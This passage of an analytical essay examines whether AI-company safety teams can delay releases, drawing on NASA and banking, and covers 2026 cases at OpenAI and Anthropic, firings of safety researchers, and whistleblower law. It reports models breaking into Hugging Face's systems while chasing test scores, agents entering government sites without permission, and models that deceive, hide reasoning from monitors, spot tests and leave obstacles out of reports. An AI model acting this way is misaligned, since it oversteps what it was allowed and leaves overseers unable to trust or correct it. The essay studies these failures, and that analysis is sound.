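The new arrangement soon faced a difficult test. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials accepted that this protected the crew. Discovery flew safely in July. The independent officials did not stop the launch, but they made sure that Griffin knew about their objection and had to answer it, whereas in 1986 the top managers had not heard that Thiokol's engineers objected.

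The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, which is weak evidence that the changes worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. Even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

### How much applies to AI companies?

The lesson about money applies most directly to AI companies. The shuttle program could buy less safety work when its budget was tight, much as product managers controlled the money for fairness tests in Ali and colleagues' study. An AI company can avoid this by funding its testers centrally. Central funding may not be enough if the testers' bonuses or shares depend on a successful launch, because the testers would then have some of the same incentives as the bank risk officers who favored derivatives.

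Banks and NASA also had outsiders watching them. Bank supervisors could give orders, but NASA's outside reviewers mostly could only advise, and NASA left the same weakness in place for 17 years. AI companies face fewer outside supervisors than banks do, so an internal safety team has less support when executives ignore it.

Another difference is that NASA could examine its boosters after a flight, and a bank's share price shows some of its losses every day, while AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on outsiders and might never affect the company's value. AI companies do have records of near misses, including the flagged transcripts of agent activity at Anthropic, most of which no person reads. As with the O-rings, these records could already contain a worrying trend that no one has pieced together.

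A technical authority would be harder to copy because it needs stable standards to enforce. NASA's engineers could specify the load a part had to withstand, while AI companies revise their thresholds several times a year and still disagree about how to measure some of the dangers. An equivalent body at an AI company would have to control changes to the thresholds as well as exceptions to them, because executives who couldn't get a waiver could otherwise change the threshold.

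A company can reverse the burden of proof without a long accident record, but nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. The company therefore has to decide before testing what evidence would be enough, and what it will do if the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI's proposal to require structured safety documentation before training continues is a step in this direction. It would work much better if someone outside the training team judged whether the documentation was convincing.

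## When have safety concerns delayed or stopped a release?

OpenAI published that proposal on September 28, 2026, the day it confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company dropped the launch because of its own tests, which suggests that its safety staff had influence, though the decision also followed two months of security incidents and growing political attention that might have stopped the model anyway.

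### The breach and the August slowdown

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test. OpenAI immediately stopped its strongest models from doing research work in which they could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI wrote in August that it had soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, thought the models had been trying to get a high test score, not pursuing a long-term scheme (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

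On August 7, OpenAI announced that it had to slow development of Astra, then unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Astra had played no part in the breach.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring a model now took about 20% as much computing power as running it.

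The slowdown on Astra is better evidence of a safety team's influence than the first restrictions are. Testers reported a result, and a rule that OpenAI had written years earlier required executives to act on it. The first restrictions came before the Astra tests, so they can't have resulted from them. Nobody had to argue for those restrictions either, because a company whose models have just attacked another company will stop what it is doing.

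The reasons for the two-week training pause are less clear. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but in its own post it named the breach as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

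OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff and from Washington. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Nolan reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses. The Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and an article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu of California described a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

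### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The finding therefore delayed the launch and added conditions, but did not stop it.

The conditions were substantial. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests from users it considered high-risk, and monitored all use of the model with tools. It gave access to a limited set of organizations first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Altman said in an interview that the new safety standard was "why it took us a while to get it out", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. The launch came less than four weeks after the August warning.

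OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehavior about half as often. But the new model was harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

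OpenAI argued that GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to, and that it broke fewer rules overall. That is a reasonable case for releasing the model, but a more cautious company could have waited. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

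Four days after the launch, the blogger Willison (2026) quoted Pachocki calling the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd, even though Pachocki thought the need for defenses against other AI systems was the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly.

Later in September, OpenAI disclosed more cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without permission. It then paused training of its most advanced models, separately from the pause in August. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The same week, OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

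The Wall Street Journal reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it that day. Saachi Jain, whose safety group had come under a research executive in the July merger, explained the decision. Ray reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what users asked without checking with them.

The main improvement OpenAI wanted from GPT-6.1 may have made this problem worse. The new model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Jain said it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. A model that keeps trying when blocked will finish more work but is also more likely to get around a deliberate restriction, and a filter can't easily separate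 these two kinds of persistence.

The Associated Press attributed the decision to concerns that unnamed OpenAI researchers had raised. OpenAI has not said who made the decision or whether the board's safety committee was involved. It has also not published a limit on how much deception it will accept, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of what Jain called "an extremely high bar".

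Holding the model back hurt OpenAI, but less than it first appears. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how OpenAI lost a major announcement the day before its annual developer conference, and how some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, so customers missed an upgrade while OpenAI kept its flagship product. The company also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it would keep most of the work it had already done.

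OpenAI also had political reasons to look careful, since its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson doubted this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He thought the company had probably made the right decision, but that no private company should be making it.

### What had changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

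OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. But if OpenAI already planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, canceling GPT-6.1 did not delay GPT-6.2.

The safety overview in OpenAI's system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra on sale, not with the model the company held back. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

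If GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than earlier models, as Jain said, and GPT-6.2 is about as deceptive as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI probably reduced the problem that had stopped the launch but did not eliminate it. Leaving out a known obstacle is a mild form of deception, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognizes tests will look better in them than it is. He seems right that the scores have become less reassuring, though nobody knows by how much.

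OpenAI also launched GPT-6.2 with stricter cybersecurity safeguards that it said could interfere with some legitimate security work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). On November 9 it introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. On November 16 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The program can have had little effect on GPT-6.2, which launched the next day.

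The best-documented change came from outside testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. The testers switched off the filters around the model and asked it for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. The model refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on October 30. OpenAI sent new versions a week later, and with the filters off, the updated model refused every request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

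The versions with all their safeguards on had refused every request, so this flaw affected a backup safeguard. Still, the report shows who raised the concern, what OpenAI changed and how long the change took. No comparable account of the decision on GPT-6.1 is public. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch, which left little time to deal with an unwelcome result.

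### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents that became public in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The incidents, one of which occurred in a government institute's test, are the most likely cause of this pause. Anthropic's formal process does not seem to have required it, just as the company's rules did not require the restrictions on Mythos Preview in April. On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It has not given exact dates for the pause, which may already have started by then.

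Anthropic probably lost less ground by pausing because OpenAI, its main competitor, also paused that summer. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work, which left fewer people to build products.

In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model because it wanted more time for security. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted, so this could be part of the summer pause.

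Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, and Dianne Penn, a head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause on general releases of new advanced models. That Penn and Amodei were the ones who explained the caution in public fits the idea that delays need a backer with responsibility for the business, but it doesn't show who first asked for them.

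Anthropic's earliest delay is harder to attribute to outside pressure. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. No breach or White House meeting had forced that choice. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the field, a position Anthropic may have given up by waiting. But Anthropic's founders had started the company because they were concerned about safety, so the people worried about a release were also the ones who decided on it.

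### Employees who doubt the strongest models can be released

On November 24, 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an account of internal debates based on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some appeared to hide their reasoning or invent a harmless cover story for the monitors.

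Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even when this was costly. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good point, since the company's own agents can still do damage.

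The article doesn't specify how many employees "many" is or how many of them work on safety, and worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. It shows that the doubts exist but doesn't show that they have stopped anything. Anthropic paused general releases six days later, so the doubts may have contributed, but Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since at least September.

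### Launches that went ahead after little testing

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-known case of rushed safety testing. The Washington Post reported that July that leaders had set the launch date in advance, which left staff about a week for the tests required by the company's new Preparedness Framework. One employee said OpenAI planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference began.

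OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests but would rethink how it did them. The system card came out in August, three months after the announcement. It rated the model a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the three other categories, and the framework allowed release at those ratings. The hurried tests may have reached the right answer, but if they had found a higher risk, anyone seeking a delay would have had to overcome a fixed launch date and a planned party.

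In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas they had about six months to test GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient without making it less thorough. Automation saves time, but it works best on dangers that people already know how to test for. OpenAI heard similar complaints about GPT-5.2, which followed an internal "code red" over competition. Executives answered that they had spent many months on the model, according to Briefly's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*.

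Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before launch and that the card was not yet due because the release was experimental. Critics said the first version of the card lacked detail. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

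When a company publishes its safety evidence after a launch, outsiders can't use it to argue for a delay, and staff who have doubts lose possible allies. A late report doesn't prove that the testing was rushed or that managers ignored its results, and Google's safety staff may have been satisfied.

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. Anyone can download such a model, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn it after a mistake. The delay lasted less than four weeks. A strong Chinese open-weight model came out the day Altman announced the delay, so OpenAI may also have wanted to improve its own.

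### Did safety teams cause these delays?

The incidents of 2026 clearly caused some of the stoppages. OpenAI restricted its research work immediately after the Hugging Face breach, and both companies stopped training after their agents misbehaved. These measures covered many projects at once. An executive can order a broad pause without knowing which model is the most dangerous, so a safety team needs to do little more than explain what went wrong.

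The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was much more selective. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and held back only GPT-6.1. The company faced political pressure all month, so pressure alone can't easily explain why it held back one model. Jain's account can explain this, because GPT-6.1 had done worse than earlier models on deception. The comparison isn't perfect, however, because the pressure grew toward the end of the month and OpenAI builds at least the Sol line for everyday work.

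The same test results might not have stopped the model in a quieter year. Suppose Corvane's testers report in March that a new model lies about its work. The chief executive thanks them but launches it anyway. In September, a month after one of the company's agents has broken into a hospital's network, they report the same finding about the next model, and he cancels the launch. The testers' work was equally good both times, but he listened the second time because of the break-in. He still needed their report to know that this model should be cancelled.

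OpenAI's record looks similar. In April 2025, expert testers thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. In September 2026, it gave up a much more important launch because the model behaved badly in tests. Between those two decisions, OpenAI had promised to let behavior problems block a launch, made its tests more rigorous and suffered a serious breach. Most likely, the incidents made executives willing to accept a loss, and the safety staff's tests determined which model they gave up.

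This also fits the prediction from research on champions that holding back an important model takes a senior backer or an existing rule. The August slowdown followed a written rule. Before the September decision, Pachocki had signed the letter and warned against racing, and Altman had called for a slower pace. The testers of GPT-4o had no such support in 2024. But the incidents prompted the letter, so it is hard to separate the effect of senior support from the effect of the incidents.

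OpenAI could largely settle how much credit its safety team deserves for holding GPT-6.1 by publishing the dates of the testers' recommendation and the executives' decision. The team deserves most of the credit if testers recommended the hold, and executives agreed, before the new incidents came out in late September. It deserves much less if executives first looked for a launch to cancel and then asked for reasons.

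Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI now makes a related argument in a proposal summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and calls for rules for every developer. Such rules would help safety teams, because executives could no longer answer a request for delay by pointing out that competitors would carry on.

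## What happens to staff who press an objection?

When an executive overrules a safety objection, the person who raised it can still write to colleagues, go to the board, consult outside experts or publish. Some of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed felt at personal risk just for raising problems with a product team, and going further usually adds to the risk. At Google and OpenAI, several people who went further lost their jobs, and the companies nearly always gave a reason other than the objection.

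### Google's Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-lead the next year. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from more text than anyone can check, and produce writing so fluent that readers assume the models understand it. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

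Google reviews its employees' papers before publication. It approved this one in October, but in November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru wanted to know who had objected and why. By her account, Google would share the criticisms only by having a manager read them to her from a confidential document.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and agreed to a clearer process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would work out a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, and told its members to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. On December 2, 2020, Kacholia replied that Google could not meet the conditions and was "accepting your resignation". Kacholia made the departure effective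 immediately because parts of the mailing-list message were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru said that she had never submitted a resignation and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned by promising to leave if Google refused her conditions. He also said that reviewers had received one day's notice instead of the two weeks Google required, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had only ever checked his own papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

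Gebru and Google mostly agree about what they wrote to each other. Gebru threatened to leave on a date to be arranged if Google did not meet her terms. Google rejected them and ended her employment the same day. A court might care whether that counts as a resignation, but her colleagues probably cared more that Google could have kept negotiating. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologized for the doubts her departure had raised but did not call it a mistake.

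Mitchell then began searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both explanations could be true, because gathering evidence against an employer may well involve breaking its rules on data.

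Their manager, Samy Bengio, had publicly supported Gebru. In February, Google moved the Ethical AI team from his group to a new responsible-AI organization under Marian Croak, an engineering vice president. Bengio announced in April that he was leaving and did not mention the dispute in his farewell message. Although he was a senior researcher, he evidently could not overrule Kacholia and Dean, so the team had a sympathetic manager but not what Witte called a power promotor.

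The team continued after all three departures. Croak said in May 2021 that Google planned to double its responsible-AI research staff to 200, and the company promised to change how it handled research reviews and sensitive exits. But Reuters had reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and managers had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. Google was adding staff after losing the two leaders most willing to criticize its technology in print. No public record shows whether the larger group affected more launches or fewer.

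The episode did not limit criticism. The paper came out in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and the dispute brought it far more readers than a conference paper usually gets.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Gebru and Mitchell could at least speak freely once they had left, but departing OpenAI staff risked losing money if they kept that freedom. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it and forbade them to reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

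Sam Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign a lot of documents. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise in return.

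A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Nobody knows how many people signed and kept quiet, partly because the agreement stopped them from mentioning it. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included promises not to criticize the company in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing them.

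In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to allow open criticism as long as staff protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and was proud of its safety record.

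The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. But without it, managers could ignore an employee's report for a year and still forbid the employee from telling anyone else.

### Dismissals at OpenAI, 2024 to early 2026

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo first reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

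In a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He had also warned some board members in a memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he said the company told him this memo was why it had fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Neither side has published the document or the investigation's findings.

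OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. It is almost impossible to prove that such a firing was retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and about as hard for OpenAI to prove that it wasn't.

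### The three researchers fired in October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Journal cited an allegation that they had passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organization (summarized in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). In a statement that day, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and breaking the company's trust (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

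All three worked on problems that were embarrassing OpenAI at the time. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

They had also spoken out publicly. On September 10, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The next day, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

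The investigation reportedly started with a leak. On September 1 The Information described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to follow. That month, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers to meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which drew on a later Journal report. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Some of the chats used disappearing messages.

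Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, denied leaking to The Information. The article had hurt them, they wrote, because it undermined their attempt to get several companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They also gave an account of each dismissal:

- Korbak said that he had tried to follow policies on outside contacts that OpenAI was still writing as the investigation went on. He said elsewhere that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
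- Balesni had been working on the agreement between companies. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. It didn't, and she later opened a sensitive email by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes.

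OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not said publicly what information each person mishandled.

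Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on October 29 what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. Their letter also described a warning reported by The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

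### Secrecy or retaliation?

OpenAI has good reasons to keep secrets. A competitor could copy a new design within months, and if the design makes models harder to monitor, that would spread the danger that worried the three researchers. Spying is also a realistic concern. Weeks before the firings became public, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. If a company can't trust its safety staff with secrets, it will probably show them less, and they will do worse work.

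Disappearing messages make an investigation harder because the company can't check what someone shared. But they are weak evidence of guilt, because many people leave the setting on for every chat. Greenblatt's job is also inconclusive evidence. OpenAI had brought in Redwood to look at the breach, so some contact with its researchers is unsurprising, but being invited to study one incident didn't give them permission to hear about model designs.

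Some facts count against the idea that OpenAI was punishing speech. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and OpenAI did not fire them for it. The three feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the outside testing program OpenAI announced in November included METR.

Other facts count against OpenAI. By the fired employees' account, it gave them little or nothing in writing, and if Wang's version is right, it fired her over an accident she had reported herself. Executives may also be less bothered by public criticism than by employees working closely with outsiders who can check what the company says. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took the firings as evidence against leaving safety to the companies in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

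The companies accused Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and these three of mishandling information. This may be a convenient excuse, since almost anyone who works with outside experts will eventually send something that a strict reader could call confidential. But people who press an objection also have more reason than their colleagues to collect documents and consult outsiders, so they may really break these rules more often. The pattern would therefore look much the same whether the companies were retaliating or enforcing their policies fairly.

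It would help to know whether OpenAI also fires people who make similar mistakes with other motives, such as an engineer who discusses a design with a friend at another company. Outsiders can't see those cases, but the directors on the Safety and Security Committee could ask for them. They could also compare the evidence with the rules in force when the messages were sent. OpenAI has not said whether the committee has done either.

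### How a dismissal affects those who stay

Research on "employee voice" examines when people tell their superiors about problems and when they keep quiet. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees. Of these, 85% could remember at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers. The number who thought speaking up would be pointless was about the same as the number who feared punishment.

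A company can silence staff without firing anyone, so avoiding dismissals isn't enough to keep people raising objections. Executives who politely ignore repeated warnings may discourage further ones about as much as a dismissal would.

In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), James Detert and Linda Treviño found that leaders several levels above an employee at a high-technology company affected whether speaking up seemed safe or useful, even with little direct contact. Employees judged these leaders partly by stories about them. This makes an unexplained firing especially damaging, because colleagues fill in the missing reason themselves. Korbak and colleagues, who are hardly neutral, similarly wrote that if last month's normal conduct now leads to dismissal, everyone has to guess "where the line is". No survey of OpenAI's staff has tested whether people there now speak less.

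Staff who fear for their jobs will probably still report an obvious emergency, but they will find it easier to keep an uncertain warning to themselves. Suppose testers at an AI company notice 40 worrying signs in a year. Ten look serious, and five of those are real dangers. The other 30 look minor, but three of them are real dangers too. Then the company fires a tester who had annoyed an executive with a false alarm, and her colleagues start reporting only what looks serious. Executives no longer hear about three of the eight real dangers. Yet reporting can seem to have improved, because they now receive 10 reports instead of 40, and half are correct instead of a fifth.

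People who report outright fraud have also suffered for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the employees who revealed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Safety researchers often can't claim, as these employees could, that they are reporting something illegal.

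### What the law protects

| Where | Who has protection | What they can report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the state's AI safety law | Contractors, most other staff, smaller dangers |
| US federal law | Private-sector staff under scattered laws, none written for AI | Particular kinds of lawbreaking, such as securities fraud | Most conduct that is dangerous but lawful |
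| European Union | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Dangers that no EU rule addresses |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger, even if no law has been broken. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with power over them or power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed. But the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If one of Corvane's testers thinks that the hospital attack could kill ten people, this part of the law doesn't protect her. The law would protect her if she reported that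 Corvane had broken its published safety framework.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for the AI law's whistleblower protections. Staff outside the safety teams can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law covers only reports of lawbreaking.

No federal law specifically protects AI staff. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if someone at OpenAI had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and told a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would extend the Act's standard to AI companies. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical wording in June 2026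 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, but it was still only a proposal in August.

A stock market listing would give Anthropic's staff some extra protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report that the company is deceiving shareholders. The Act would cover a researcher who reported Anthropic because they believed it had misled investors about a model's dangers, but not one who thought the company had described the dangers honestly and objected only to the model's release.

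EU law covers more people. Its whistleblower directive has formally applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and staff can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office. Breaches include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without technically violating it. The AI Act also requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a report that a company has done this badly could qualify even if no specific rule forbids releasing the model. It is less certain how far these protections help an employee in San Francisco.

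Retaliation is hard to prove, so both California and the EU can shift the burden of proof to the employer. In the EU, once an employee shows that she made a protected report and was then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds. California first requires her to show that the report contributed to her treatment. Both rules apply only if she made a protected report. Under California's AI law, talking to METR or to a researcher at Redwood would not count as a protected report, because neither is a public authority or someone inside the company.

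## Does resigning in protest help?

An employee whose objection has failed can also leave and say publicly why. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organization ("exit") with staying and complaining ("voice").

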